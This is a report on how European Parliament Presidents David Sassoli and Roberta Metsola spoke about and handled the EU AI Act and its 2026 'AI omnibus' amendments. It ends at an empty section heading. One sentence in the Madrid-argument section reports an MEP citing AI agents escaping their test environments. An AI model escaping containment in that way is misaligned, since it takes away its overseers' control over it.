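# European Parliament Presidents David Sassoli and Roberta Metsola on AI regulation

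## The President's powers and Sassoli's record on AI, 2019 to 2022

The President of the European Parliament chairs and represents the European Union's directly elected chamber. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) elect one of their number to the post at the start and midpoint of each five-year term. Two people have held it during the making of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. David Sassoli, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), presided from July 2019 until his death in January 2022. Roberta Metsola, a Maltese politician from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), has presided since. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, under Sassoli. Parliament adopted it in March 2024, under Metsola, and agreed with the member states in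 May 2026 to amend it through the "AI omnibus" (Eunews, 2026).

Sassoli came to politics after 20 years in journalism, during which he anchored the eight o'clock news on Italy's Tg1, as Luca recalls in *Two years without David Sassoli* (2024). He died in office on 11 January 2022, aged 65, with his term almost over. Metsola, then first vice-president, stood in for a week until MEPs elected her on 18 January. MEPs re-elected her in July 2024 for a second term that ends in January 2027.

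Metsola wants a third term, which no president has had. People close to her told the Spanish news agency EFE on 7 December 2026 that she would stand, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Roberta Metsola intenționează să candideze pentru un al treilea mandat* (2026). The EPP was to pick its candidate on 9 December, and she would probably have no rival. AOinform's *Мецола хочет в третий раз возглавить Европарламент* (2026), which relays Politico, gives 19 January 2027 as the date of the vote by all MEPs. Outside her party, the Socialists argue that an informal deal among the centrist groups entitles them to the presidency, as Euronews reported in *Metsola's re-election drive puts Socialists under pressure* (2026). In late November, they and the liberal group Renew broke off coalition talks with the EPP, according to Euronews' *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP* (2026). By 7 December,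 Euronews' *Metsola’s third-term bid faces centrist tensions* (2026) described her re-election as uncertain.

### What a president can do about a law

The EU treaties and Parliament's rules of procedure give the President considerable control over how Parliament works but very little over the content of laws.

The President's most visible duty is chairing plenary, the sitting of all MEPs where final votes take place. The President opens and closes sittings, calls speakers, rules on whether amendments are admissible, puts texts to the vote and announces the results. A President who wants to join a debate must leave the chair until the debate ends. The President often delegates the work of chairing to one of the 14 vice-presidents.

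Outside the chamber, the President chairs two smaller bodies. The Conference of Presidents, made up of the President and the leaders of the political groups, draws up the plenary agenda, proposes special committees and settles disputes between committees over who handles a bill. It decides by consensus where possible. Otherwise, each group leader's vote is weighted by the size of the group, so the President has influence but no bloc of votes. The Bureau, made up of the President and the vice-presidents, decides administrative matters, including the use of AI tools inside Parliament. The President votes in the Bureau and has the casting vote in a tie.

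The President also speaks for Parliament to the heads of state or government. Article 235 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the European Council, the leaders' regular meeting, to invite the President to be heard, and by custom the President speaks at the start. The speech mostly presents Parliament's views. When Sassoli first addressed the leaders, in October 2019, he used "we" to welcome the withdrawal agreement and promised that Parliament would examine it closely, according to the Brexit extract in Parliament's press release. A president can also raise a personal cause, as Sassoli later did, but listeners have to work out which statements are Parliament's position and which are the President's own.

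Under Article 297 of the same treaty, the presidents of Parliament and of the Council (the ministers of the member states) sign every law that the two institutions pass jointly. Parliament's rules require its President to sign once the text is final and the procedure complete, so the President cannot veto a law. Metsola's signature on the AI Act is therefore no evidence of what she thinks of it.

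Committee members, rather than the President, shape a bill's content. Each bill goes to one of Parliament's standing committees, or sometimes to two jointly. The committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who leads the work on the bill, and the other groups appoint "shadow" rapporteurs to follow it for them. The rapporteur drafts a report with proposed changes, negotiates amendments with the shadows, and later leads Parliament's negotiating team. The rapporteur is therefore normally the best starting point for finding out why an EU law contains a particular ban or exemption.

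### The AI Act and the route it took

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies to AI systems sold or used in the EU. It prohibits some practices outright because their risk is unacceptable. It allows high-risk systems, meaning those in uses the law lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, only under strict duties. Some lower-risk systems face only transparency duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have obligations of their own on transparency, copyright and the disclosure of training content, with heavier ones for the most powerful models, and a European AI Office inside the Commission enforces them. EP Think Tank's *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024), written by Parliament's own research service, credits MEPs with a longer list of bans and with high-risk status for systems that influence voters. It also credits them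 with a duty to assess what high-risk systems do to fundamental rights, and with the public's right to complain and to get explanations of certain decisions. (A parliamentary service has every reason to present Parliament's part generously, though these are concrete changes to the Commission's draft.)

Normally, only the Commission can propose an EU law. In Parliament, the lead committee votes on its report, and the committee or plenary gives the rapporteur a mandate to negotiate. The Council settles its own position. Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in trilogue, a closed negotiation on the final wording. If they reach a deal, plenary and the Council each vote on the text, the presidents of both institutions sign it, and it appears in the EU's Official Journal. Parliament's President announces a committee's decision to negotiate, chairs votes and signs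 the result, but cannot change a clause alone at any of these steps.

### Sassoli's own words on AI

Sassoli said little about AI. He spoke much more often, and with more conviction, about who has access to the internet and who controls it.

In his inaugural speech of 3 July 2019, in the text that Luca reproduces, Sassoli named the digital revolution among the great changes of the time, alongside climate change and migration. He asked for rules that would reconcile technological progress and business development with the protection of workers and people. This call for regulation was very general. It came in a paragraph on the social market economy, and he did not mention AI.

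Sassoli's clearest known remarks on AI date from 28 February 2020, when he gave an address in Rome at the presentation of the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a document committing its signatories to AI that keeps human beings at the centre. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, presented the document and signed it along with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The statement under Sassoli's name on the Rome Call website warns that ungoverned globalisation can push people to the margins, and that AI may allow "an enormous concentration of power to the detriment of the most vulnerable". It calls for policies that use the gains of technology while respecting existing social standards. The attribution is slightly uncertain because the site prints the same words under the name of Paolo Benanti, its scientific director, presumably through an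 editing error.

His remarks to the Italian news agency Adnkronos that day, carried by Quotidiano di Ragusa, are firmer evidence because they come from an interview and have more to do with law. Sassoli first said that Parliament was very engaged on robotics and AI, and that a public discussion would now start around the White Paper, the consultation document on AI that the Commission had published nine days earlier. He then said that AI cut off from values could become pervasive in people's lives and in the life of states, and that Europe needed reflection leading to a legal model of protection, "possibilmente comune" (a common one, if possible).

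Sassoli's brief call for legislation came about fourteen months before the Commission proposed any. In the interview, he did not say which uses of AI he would ban, who should be liable for harm or how strict the rules should be, and he did not suggest anything like the risk tiers of the later law. His wish to combine values and innovation was widely shared in Brussels in early 2020. His worry about concentrated power was more distinctive, and it fits what he later said about the internet.

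Accounts disagree about whether Sassoli signed the Rome Call. Quotidiano di Ragusa counts him among the signatories. Rome Call's *The First Signatories* lists five other people and records separately that he attended and gave an address. The organisers' list is the better authority on who signed their own document. Sassoli therefore took part as Parliament's President, but there is no good reason to think he committed himself or Parliament to the Rome Call's principles.

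### Internet access as a right

Sassoli took up internet access as a cause in an exchange of letters in July 2020. Romano Prodi, a former Italian prime minister and Commission president, wrote to him that a digital connection had become as decisive for life as water or food. Sassoli replied in the newspaper la Repubblica on 24 July. The pandemic had just pushed work and school online, and he argued that people who could not get online because of geography, money or social position had been heavily marginalised, according to Eunews's summary of the letter (2020). He defended net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic alike, as deeply democratic, and thought the EU could lead in setting world standards for equal access. His central claim was the headline of Agence Europe's report, *Internet access must become new human right, says David Sassoli* (2020).

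In a text from the same month, Sassoli wrote that Europeans think of the web too much "in terms of platforms and algorithms, and less in terms of rights", and that seemingly technical questions often need democratic answers. He also wanted public institutions, businesses and citizens to talk to each other under new leadership, in order to favour "distributive and non-monopolistic logics". Xnet, a Spanish digital-rights group, quotes the text in its tribute *The legacy of David Sassoli*. The passage shows a general suspicion of algorithms, but he was writing about the web, and it would be a stretch to read it as a position on AI regulation.

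He took the argument to the EU's leaders at their special summit of 1 and 2 October 2020. Most of the speech concerned the recovery, migration and the long-term budget, on which he insisted that Parliament was "not obstructing anything". Wired-Gov's *Sassoli on budget negotiations* (2020) reports that he also named lack of internet access as a cause of widening inequality and said that access "should be seen as a new human right". He had argued this in the press under his own name ten weeks before, so it is reasonable to take it as his view. His remarks on the budget are weaker evidence of his opinions, because he was defending Parliament's demands in a live negotiation.

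On 28 October he opened a debate on the same theme in Parliament with Prodi, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee and Xnet founder Simona Levi. Sassoli said that anyone who wants to shrink democratic space starts by limiting access to the internet, and that too many people risked being left behind for good. According to Eunews (2020), von der Leyen brought up AI, calling its potential enormous and its ethical questions important, while the remarks it reports from Sassoli are about access and rights.

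The debate's one practical result was a report that Sassoli commissioned, "Proposal for a Sovereign and Democratic Digitalisation of Europe", which Levi wrote. Xnet also points out that the Commission's draft declaration on digital rights acknowledged Sassoli's pioneering role in promoting internet access as a human right, though Levi founded Xnet, so it is hardly a neutral judge of Sassoli's legacy. Still, a president can commission a study on his own initiative, and Sassoli used that power for a study of digital rights in general.

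### What Parliament did on AI under him

In 2020 Parliament set up the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which started work that September. Special committees study a subject and make recommendations, but they do not handle bills. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, AIDA's mandate was to explore the effect of AI on the EU economy, analyse the approach of other countries and chart a way forward. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from Renew, chaired it, and Axel Voss, a German from the EPP, wrote its report. Sassoli's formal role came at the start, when he chaired the Conference of Presidents, which proposes special committees to plenary. The group leaders made that decision collectively, so his role in it does not make AIDA his project.

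The committee adopted its recommendations in March 2022 by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, and plenary approved them on 3 May by 495 to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030*. Sassoli had died almost four months before the plenary vote. The report warned that the EU had fallen behind in the race for technological leadership. It advised against always regulating AI as a technology and favoured rules in proportion to the risk of a particular use. The report emphasised competitiveness, while Sassoli had emphasised marginalisation, which is another reason not to treat it as a statement of his views.

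In October 2020 plenary adopted three resolutions on AI, part of a batch of six texts on digital platforms and high-risk technologies. European Interest's *MEPs debate new “AI Act” with EC VP Margrethe Vestager* lists the rapporteurs:

| Subject | Rapporteur | Group | Type of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical framework for AI and robotics | Iban García del Blanco (Spain) | S&D | Legislative |
| Civil liability for AI | Axel Voss (Germany) | EPP | Legislative |
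| Intellectual property and AI | Stéphane Séjourné (France) | Renew | Own-initiative |

A "legislative" report here is a formal request to the Commission to propose a law, which the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. An own-initiative report states Parliament's opinion. Neither creates binding rules. The ethics resolution is not a reliable guide to what Sassoli wanted, even though García del Blanco sat in his group. García del Blanco had to assemble a majority across several groups, and the presidency gave Sassoli no part in drafting it. Sassoli's role in the October vote was that of a presiding officer.

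The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament's first substantial response came from the Internal Market Committee and AIDA, which questioned Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, in a joint debate. Anna Cavazzini, the German Green who chaired the Internal Market Committee, asked for human oversight and tough enforcement against discrimination, while Tudorache wanted to protect citizens' rights and remove unnecessary burdens on companies, as European Interest reported. These statements came from the people responsible for working on the bill rather than from Sassoli.

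His plenary record supports the same conclusion. *414 Plenary speeches of David Maria SASSOLI*, compiled by Parltrack, a site that tracks Parliament's proceedings, consists largely of orders of business, voting results, tributes, the signing of acts and debates around European Council meetings. None of the 414 titles mentions artificial intelligence, so he probably never gave a plenary speech devoted to it. He could still have commented on AI during a debate on a summit or on the State of the Union.

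The proposal also set off a contest over which committee would lead. The bill was written as product rules for the single market, which favoured the Internal Market Committee, but it also covered police use of facial recognition and other matters that the Civil Liberties Committee regarded as its own. Late in 2021 the Conference of Presidents gave the two committees a joint lead, each with its own rapporteur. This was probably the most important decision on the AI Act made in a body that Sassoli chaired, because it determined who would write Parliament's version. But the group leaders reached it by bargaining, and their weighted votes would have decided the matter if they had failed to agree, so the outcome does not show which committee Sassoli himself would have chosen.

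## What Metsola said when Parliament voted on the AI Act

Metsola backed an EU law on AI in April 2021, nine months before she became President. The Commission had not yet formally proposed the law, but its plans had leaked, and the news site Lovin Malta asked Metsola and another Maltese MEP about them. The site's article, *Maltese MEPs Back EU Plans To Ban Dangerous And Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, describes her only as a Nationalist Party MEP, though she was also a vice-president of Parliament.

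She called AI a force for good in fields such as research and robotics, and wanted European scientists, engineers and companies to be able to use it while limiting the risks. She backed bans on indiscriminate mass surveillance and on AI that manipulates people's vulnerabilities, as well as the planned fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global turnover. She said an ethical framework and transparency for users had to be at the centre of decision-making, adding "I cannot stress this enough". She wanted the EU to become a global leader in regulating AI.

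The other MEP, Alex Agius Saliba of the Labour Party, was more specific. He worried that recruitment software might discriminate, and he thought the planned exemption for military uses could be "quite problematic". The plans also exempted systems that authorities use to safeguard public security. Metsola does not mention either exemption in her quoted remarks.

This interview is probably the best evidence of what Metsola herself thought about the Act, because Parliament did not yet have a position on the plans for her to represent. The setting was friendly, though. The article belonged to a series that Parliament partly funded, and a politician risks little by expressing general support for a leaked draft.

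### The vote of 14 June 2023

In June 2023, when Metsola was President, Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, to approve the text its negotiators would take into trilogue. The two rapporteurs who had led the work were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the S&D, for the Internal Market Committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, the former AIDA chair, for the Civil Liberties Committee.

The verbatim record of the vote, the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023), contains short speeches by both men. They address a "Madam President", but the record does not name her and includes no remarks from her. Tudorache told MEPs that 300 media outlets had reported on the earlier committee vote and that 99.6% of the reports were positive. After the plenary vote, he asked for the file to go back to negotiations, which were to start that evening.

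Metsola spoke at the press conference after the vote, alongside the two rapporteurs. According to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, she said that the rules were "perfectly consistent" with the EU's will to lead the world in digital innovation based on values such as privacy. She added, "Europe is leading and will continue to lead in AI legislation". IR Magazine's *EU parliament approves first landmark AI regulation* (2023) reports that she predicted the Act would set the global standard for years to come. She said that legislators should seize the opportunities of innovation without "being afraid of the future", but that AI needed "clear boundaries and limits". Every technological advance, she said, had to go together with fundamental rights and democratic values.

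Novinite's *MEPs approved the first set of Regulations on Risk Management* (2023) gives the fullest account of Metsola's remarks. Its quotations seem to have been translated into Bulgarian and back, so they are a better guide to her meaning than to her wording. By this account, she called the text balanced and human-oriented and said that emotions, will and judgement belong to people and cannot be digitised. Malta Daily's *EU Parliament approves world first rules on AI* (2023) reported that she said "We're making history" on social media.

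The text she was presenting banned live facial recognition in public places outright, which was stricter than her own party, the EPP, wanted. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* reports that the EPP made a last-minute attempt to let the police use it and lost. Nothing in the reports of her press conference suggests she mentioned this defeat.

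### The agreement of December 2023

The trilogue ended in a deal late on 8 December 2023, after about 37 hours of talks. France, Germany and Italy had pressed late in the process to weaken parts of the bill, and Parliament's team resisted. The hardest questions were how to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and how far to exempt police and security services.

Anchorage Daily News' *EU reaches deal on landmark AI bill, racing ahead of US* (2023) quotes Metsola calling the legislation "avant-garde" and "comprehensive". She repeated that it would set the "global standard" and said it was about "Europe taking the lead" in its own responsible way. The article doesn't give the occasion for these remarks. They closely match her June statement, so the reporters may have reused some of it, or she may have stuck to a script. She had a smaller public role at this stage. The European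 Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release on the deal quotes Benifei and Tudorache, who held the press conference with the Spanish minister Carme Artigas and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market.

Six days later, Metsola mentioned the deal in her *Speech at the European Council* (2023), which is mostly about Ukraine, enlargement and the EU budget. She named the AI Act once, without making any argument about AI, in a list of agreements meant to persuade the EU's heads of state or government that they could also agree on revising the long-term budget. "We have achieved things that seemed impossible," she told them. At another summit in early 2024, she named the Act among the files that Parliament wanted to close before the June elections, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EP President Metsola at EUCO*.

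The deal was still somewhat uncertain. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that France and Germany were among the states asking for lighter rules, including for the most powerful models, until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February.

### Adoption and signature, 2024

Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Metsola said afterwards that it would allow Europeans to be "world leaders in digital and tech innovation based on EU democratic values", according to DW's *European Parliament gives final approval to landmark AI law* (2024). ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024) reports that she was "proud", on behalf of MEPs, of an act that "combines leadership, innovation and the respect for fundamental rights". In a post quoted by CNBC Africa's *World's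 first major act to regulate AI passed by European lawmakers*, she wrote that AI was already part of daily life and would now be part of EU legislation too.

Metsola's remaining duties were formal. In the adopted text, the European Parliament (2024) told its President to send the result to the Council, the Commission and national parliaments. The Council approved the Act on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, according to the Council's timeline. Metsola had no power to refuse to sign the Act, and she signed it for Parliament on 13 June, the date in the law's full title.

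From the 2021 interview to the final vote, Metsola repeatedly claimed that Europe leads, that rights set the limits, and that the law serves innovation. The text that MEPs adopted supports some of these claims better than others.

### Europe leads

Metsola had good reason to speak of leading in legislation. Benifei called the Act the world's first "horizontal" law on AI, meaning one that covers all sectors. In December 2023, the US Congress was still in the early stages of drafting anything comparable.

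Tudorache told Anchorage Daily News that legislators elsewhere were studying the EU's approach for their own bills, and predicted that the Act would be a model for many of them. He had been more careful in June, when he said that the "Brussels effect", by which EU rules shape law and business practice abroad, "will not suffice" for AI because the technology is the same everywhere and like-minded democracies need to work together. Metsola did not include that qualification when she predicted a global standard.

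Metsola also made stronger claims for the Act over time. In June 2023 she said the rules were consistent with Europe's wish to lead in innovation, and by March 2024 she was saying they would allow it to lead. Little in the Act supports the later claim. Anchorage Daily News noted that AI research and development was already more advanced in the United States and Britain. Andreas Liebl, who ran the appliedAI Initiative, a German centre that promotes AI development, expected the law to make some innovations "just not possible or economically feasible anymore".

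### Rights set the limits

The adopted law bans social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and AI that manipulates behaviour or exploits people's vulnerabilities. Metsola had asked for the last of these in 2021. But Parliament made concessions between the two votes, mostly on policing, as a comparison of IAPP's account of the June text with DW's report and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release of March 2024 shows.

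| Use of AI | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Adopted law, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | Banned | Banned in principle, with exceptions for the police |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in workplaces, schools and law enforcement | Banned in workplaces and schools |
| Predictive policing | Banned where it uses profiling and location data | Banned where it relies solely on profiling people or assessing their characteristics |
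| Recommender systems of the largest social networks | High-risk | Content recommendation generally low-risk |

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had praised the June text for "decisively protecting people against live facial recognition", in a statement carried by EUbusiness (2023). The campaign group Access Now also welcomed the ban on live facial recognition, but objected that companies could assess for themselves whether their systems escaped the high-risk category, and that the text contained no bans on AI used on migrants. On the day of the December deal, critics of the police exemptions published an open letter accusing governments and technology companies of trying to legalise discriminatory police AI. After the final vote, Amnesty International complained that the EU had put industry and law enforcement ahead of human rights.

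Defenders of the Act could point to its conditions on police use. According to Parliament's press release, police use is allowed only in listed situations, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It must be limited in time and place and authorised in advance by a judge or an administrative authority. The fundamental rights assessment that MEPs had secured also covers banking and insurance. Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the bill for the Greens, called the result "a quantum leap towards ethical and sustainable AI governance" in a Greens/EFA statement. The European Consumer Organisation welcomed the ban on social scoring and the chance for consumers to join collective claims for compensation, according to EUbusiness.

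Amnesty was right about the police exceptions. They are narrowly worded, but a camera used to find one suspect still scans everyone who walks past, and Parliament had voted nine months earlier to forbid that. Amnesty's complaint about industry is less convincing, since the rules on powerful models survived pressure from Paris, Berlin and Rome. Breton's summary on X was "Democracy 1 - Lobby 0". Rights did set limits, as Metsola said, but security interests loosened some of those limits after she first praised them. Her 2021 wording would have allowed for this, because she had opposed "indiscriminate" surveillance and the police exceptions are for targeted searches.

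### The law serves innovation

The Act's main provision for innovators is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can develop and test a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. National authorities must set up these sandboxes and open them to small firms and start-ups. At the June 2023 press conference, Tudorache said the law put no unnecessary barriers to business because its heavy obligations fell only on high-risk uses. "We have decided not to regulate the technology itself", he said. He also thought the mandate for technical standards would spare companies the struggle with legal definitions they had faced under the EU's data protection law.

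That defence was weaker by the time of the final vote, because the adopted law's duties for general-purpose models apply however the models are used. There may be good reasons for this, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to leave the technology alone.

Italy's Five Star Movement, which did not join the other main Italian parties in voting for the Act, warned of "entry barriers, increasing divides and discouraging European innovation". BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, asked for support for innovative companies and easier access to capital. These requests mainly pointed to something the Act left out, since sandboxes do not provide money. Breton had already answered the general charge that the Act would discourage innovation in December, when *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023) called it "a launchpad for EU startups and researchers". Nobody could test that claim,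 or Metsola's similar one, in March 2024, because most of the duties were at least two years away and the authorities had yet to set up the sandboxes.

### Speaking for a majority

About 80% of the MEPs who took part supported the June 2023 text, and about 85% supported the final one. Metsola was speaking for them, and she made this explicit in March 2024 when she expressed pride on their behalf. In June 2023 she had another reason not to voice reservations, because Parliament's negotiators were about to start talks with the Council and any doubt from the President would have weakened their position.

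Axel Voss, the EPP member who had written AIDA's report, could speak more freely than Metsola. In To Vima's *Axel Voss*, he called the Act an important step forward and more future-proof than many earlier digital laws. He also said that time pressure before the elections had left it with a vague text and an over-complicated system of governance, so that Parliament was sending a "mixed message". Metsola may have agreed with all of this, but a President announcing a result would have been unlikely to say so.

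Metsola praised two different laws in nearly the same terms, which is the strongest reason for caution in interpreting her statements. The June text banned live facial recognition outright and the final one let the police use it, but her statements don't show which she preferred. They are better evidence of what she wanted to emphasise. She had stressed European leadership, ethical limits and the benefits of AI when speaking only for herself, so she probably believed in all three. But it would be a mistake to read her praise as a judgement on how the Act would work in practice, and she gave no hint at either vote of the doubts she voiced in October 2024.

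## Metsola's speeches on applying and simplifying the AI Act

In October 2024, seven months after Parliament adopted the AI Act, Metsola and her cabinet assessed it differently. Her cabinet drafted a speech for Vice-President Nicolae Ștefănuță to give on her behalf at a meeting of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, in Geneva on 16 October. The cabinet wrote in the draft, the European Parliament's *Harnessing Science, Technology, and Innovation for a Peaceful and Sustainable Future* (2024), that the Act "strikes the right balance between innovation and safety". On 31 October, Metsola told a banking conference in Madrid that the "jury's still out on whether we found this balance", according to Schickler's *‘Era of government stability is over,’ says EU Parliament President*.

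The Madrid remark is much better evidence of what Metsola thought than the Geneva text. She made it in person, and it went against the position she had taken on Parliament's behalf in March. Her staff wrote the Geneva text for Ștefănuță to read out, and he may have changed it on the day. Both statements also suited their audiences. The EU wanted other countries' legislators to support common standards for AI, and bankers generally like to hear doubts about regulation.

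Her doubts also matched the mood in Brussels. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had recently appeared, and on 8 November EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution", as the Council recalled in a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles. In Madrid, Metsola declined to give the favourable verdict her own staff had written two weeks earlier, but she did not say that the Act had got the balance wrong.

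### The argument in Madrid

Metsola asked whether AI, which was "still essentially growing" and was going to "take over a big chunk of our lives", could be regulated. She worried that Europe might have "the first ever piece of legislation" on AI, but that if it stifled innovation and creativity, "then we are restricting ourselves". Her reasoning seems to be that rules written while AI is still developing may stifle innovation, so being first to legislate may do Europe more harm than good.

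She was clearly right that AI was still developing. The Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while the bill was going through Parliament. In 2026 they also had to extend the list of banned practices, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus. They explained in its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give a law's reasons, that "technological and societal developments" since 2024 had included the spread of AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

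It doesn't follow that legislators should have waited. In both cases they added rules for a new technology to an existing law, which was probably quicker than starting from nothing. Metsola's point that AI will take over much of people's lives is also at least as good a reason to regulate it as to hold back. Defenders of the Act can also reply, as Tudorache did in June 2023, that most of its duties apply to uses such as hiring or policing, which change more slowly than the models do. Sergey Lagodinsky, the German Green who had followed the original bill, reached the opposite conclusion to Metsola in a plenary debate in October 2026. According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), he cited reports of AI agents escaping their test environments as a reason for stronger safeguards.

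Metsola's claim that early rules stifle innovation was only a worry when she made it, because the Act had been in force for three months and its first bans did not apply until February 2025. Some evidence for her view has appeared since. In the omnibus's recitals, legislators conceded that companies faced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", but they blamed technical standards and national authorities that were not ready on time, rather than the Act's duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) does blame the duties, arguing that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

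Most of those duties do not apply yet, so nobody can measure the effect of applying them. If they have held back innovation so far, it is because companies have spent money preparing for them or have kept products off the market.

Being first to regulate AI would harm Europe mainly if the rules stifle innovation, and Metsola put this part of her argument conditionally. An American company selling in the EU has the same duties as a European one, but a European start-up is still likely to find them more burdensome because it usually sells at home first and has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost. Europe was already behind in AI research before it had any AI law, so the Act cannot have caused that gap, though it could widen it.

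The Act's defenders reply that going first gives Europe influence. Alex Agius Saliba, the Maltese Labour MEP who had discussed the leaked plans alongside Metsola in 2021, said in the October 2026 debate that the EU had "led the way on AI governance" and should now convene a global forum with the United States and China. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of Metsola's EPP, disagreed, arguing that Europe can shape the world's rules only if it also leads in building the technology. Kokalari has a point about bargaining power, but she was not describing a disadvantage of legislating first, since Europe would want stronger AI companies with or without the Act.

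Metsola had spent 2023 and early 2024 praising Europe for being first, so her Madrid remarks were a change of emphasis. They were part of her broader complaint to the bankers that the EU needed to "stop and take stock" of its legislation, and not only in finance and the economy.

### Simplification in general, 2025 and 2026

Metsola regularly repeated this broader complaint but mostly stopped mentioning the AI Act when she did. In *Metsola calls to “re-launch Europe as a global power”*, Parliament's press service summarised her keynote speech of 13 May 2025 as a call for a Europe "with less regulation and more innovation". Metsola herself said she wanted a Europe where "bureaucracy is cut drastically" and where businesses, researchers, engineers and coders had the space to compete. The quoted remarks do not mention AI. Her Copenhagen address of 1 October 2025 also dealt with simplification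 in general.

Metsola did mention the AI rules when she addressed the European Council on 19 March 2026, after the Commission had proposed the omnibus. She told the leaders, "Next week, parliament will adopt its position on simplifying AI rules", then moved on to Parliament's business for April (full speech reposted by Roadblock Radio, 2026). This was mostly a routine announcement of the timetable, but she made it while arguing that Europe had to become an economic force, so she was presenting the change to the AI Act as part of that effort.

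The stronger lines in the same address were about the economy as a whole and do not state Metsola's view of AI regulation. The business news site MaltaCEOs reports that she said Europe must be "ready – and able – to take risks" and mentioned simplification packages on chemicals and mid-sized companies. The Brussels Times' *Parliament president warns EU risks lagging in growth, energy, security shifts* quotes her calling for "simplification at all levels", including in financial services.

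She also proposed exploring a European version of SPRIND, the German agency that funds breakthrough technologies. The proposal may matter more to AI companies than the rest of the speech, because a lack of capital was one of the employers' main complaints when Parliament adopted the Act.

### The AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly because preparations for the AI Act were running late. The duties for many high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. However, Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, written for Parliament's research service, that the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready and that there were delays in naming the national authorities.

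The Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees again shared the lead. Kokalari was rapporteur for the first and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, for the second. Plenary adopted Parliament's position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, the European Parliament announced. Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. Plenary approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The Council approved it on 29 June, and Metsola signed the law for Parliament on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun to apply.

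| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, policing and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
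| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The delay also gives companies 16 more months to start selling, for example, recruitment software that may never have to comply. A high-risk system on the market before its new date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

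Several duties also became lighter. AI components that only assist users or improve performance no longer count as "safety components", a label that would make them high-risk, unless their failure could endanger health or safety. Companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category now get some of the concessions meant for smaller firms, including lower maximum fines. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

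Machines no longer come directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

The main addition is a ban on "nudifier" apps, which MEPs had put into Parliament's position. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. A company may not market a system intended to produce such material, or a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, unless the generator has reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Pisonero Hernández writes in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that it followed a scandal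 over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Besides deregulating, the omnibus gives the AI Office more to supervise, including systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines.

Metsola's known comments on the omnibus are brief. Two days after the final vote, she told the European Council that Parliament and the Council had reached agreements on "simplifying rules on artificial intelligence, midcaps, and the three defence files". She presented these as Parliament's "side of the ledger" in the speech, which the European Parliament published as *Metsola to EU leaders*. She was using the agreements to show that Parliament had done its part, much as she had used the AI Act in December 2023. This speech and the one in Madrid suggest that she welcomed the omnibus, but her remarks do not show whether she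 thought it went far enough or what she thought of the ban.

### Objections to the omnibus

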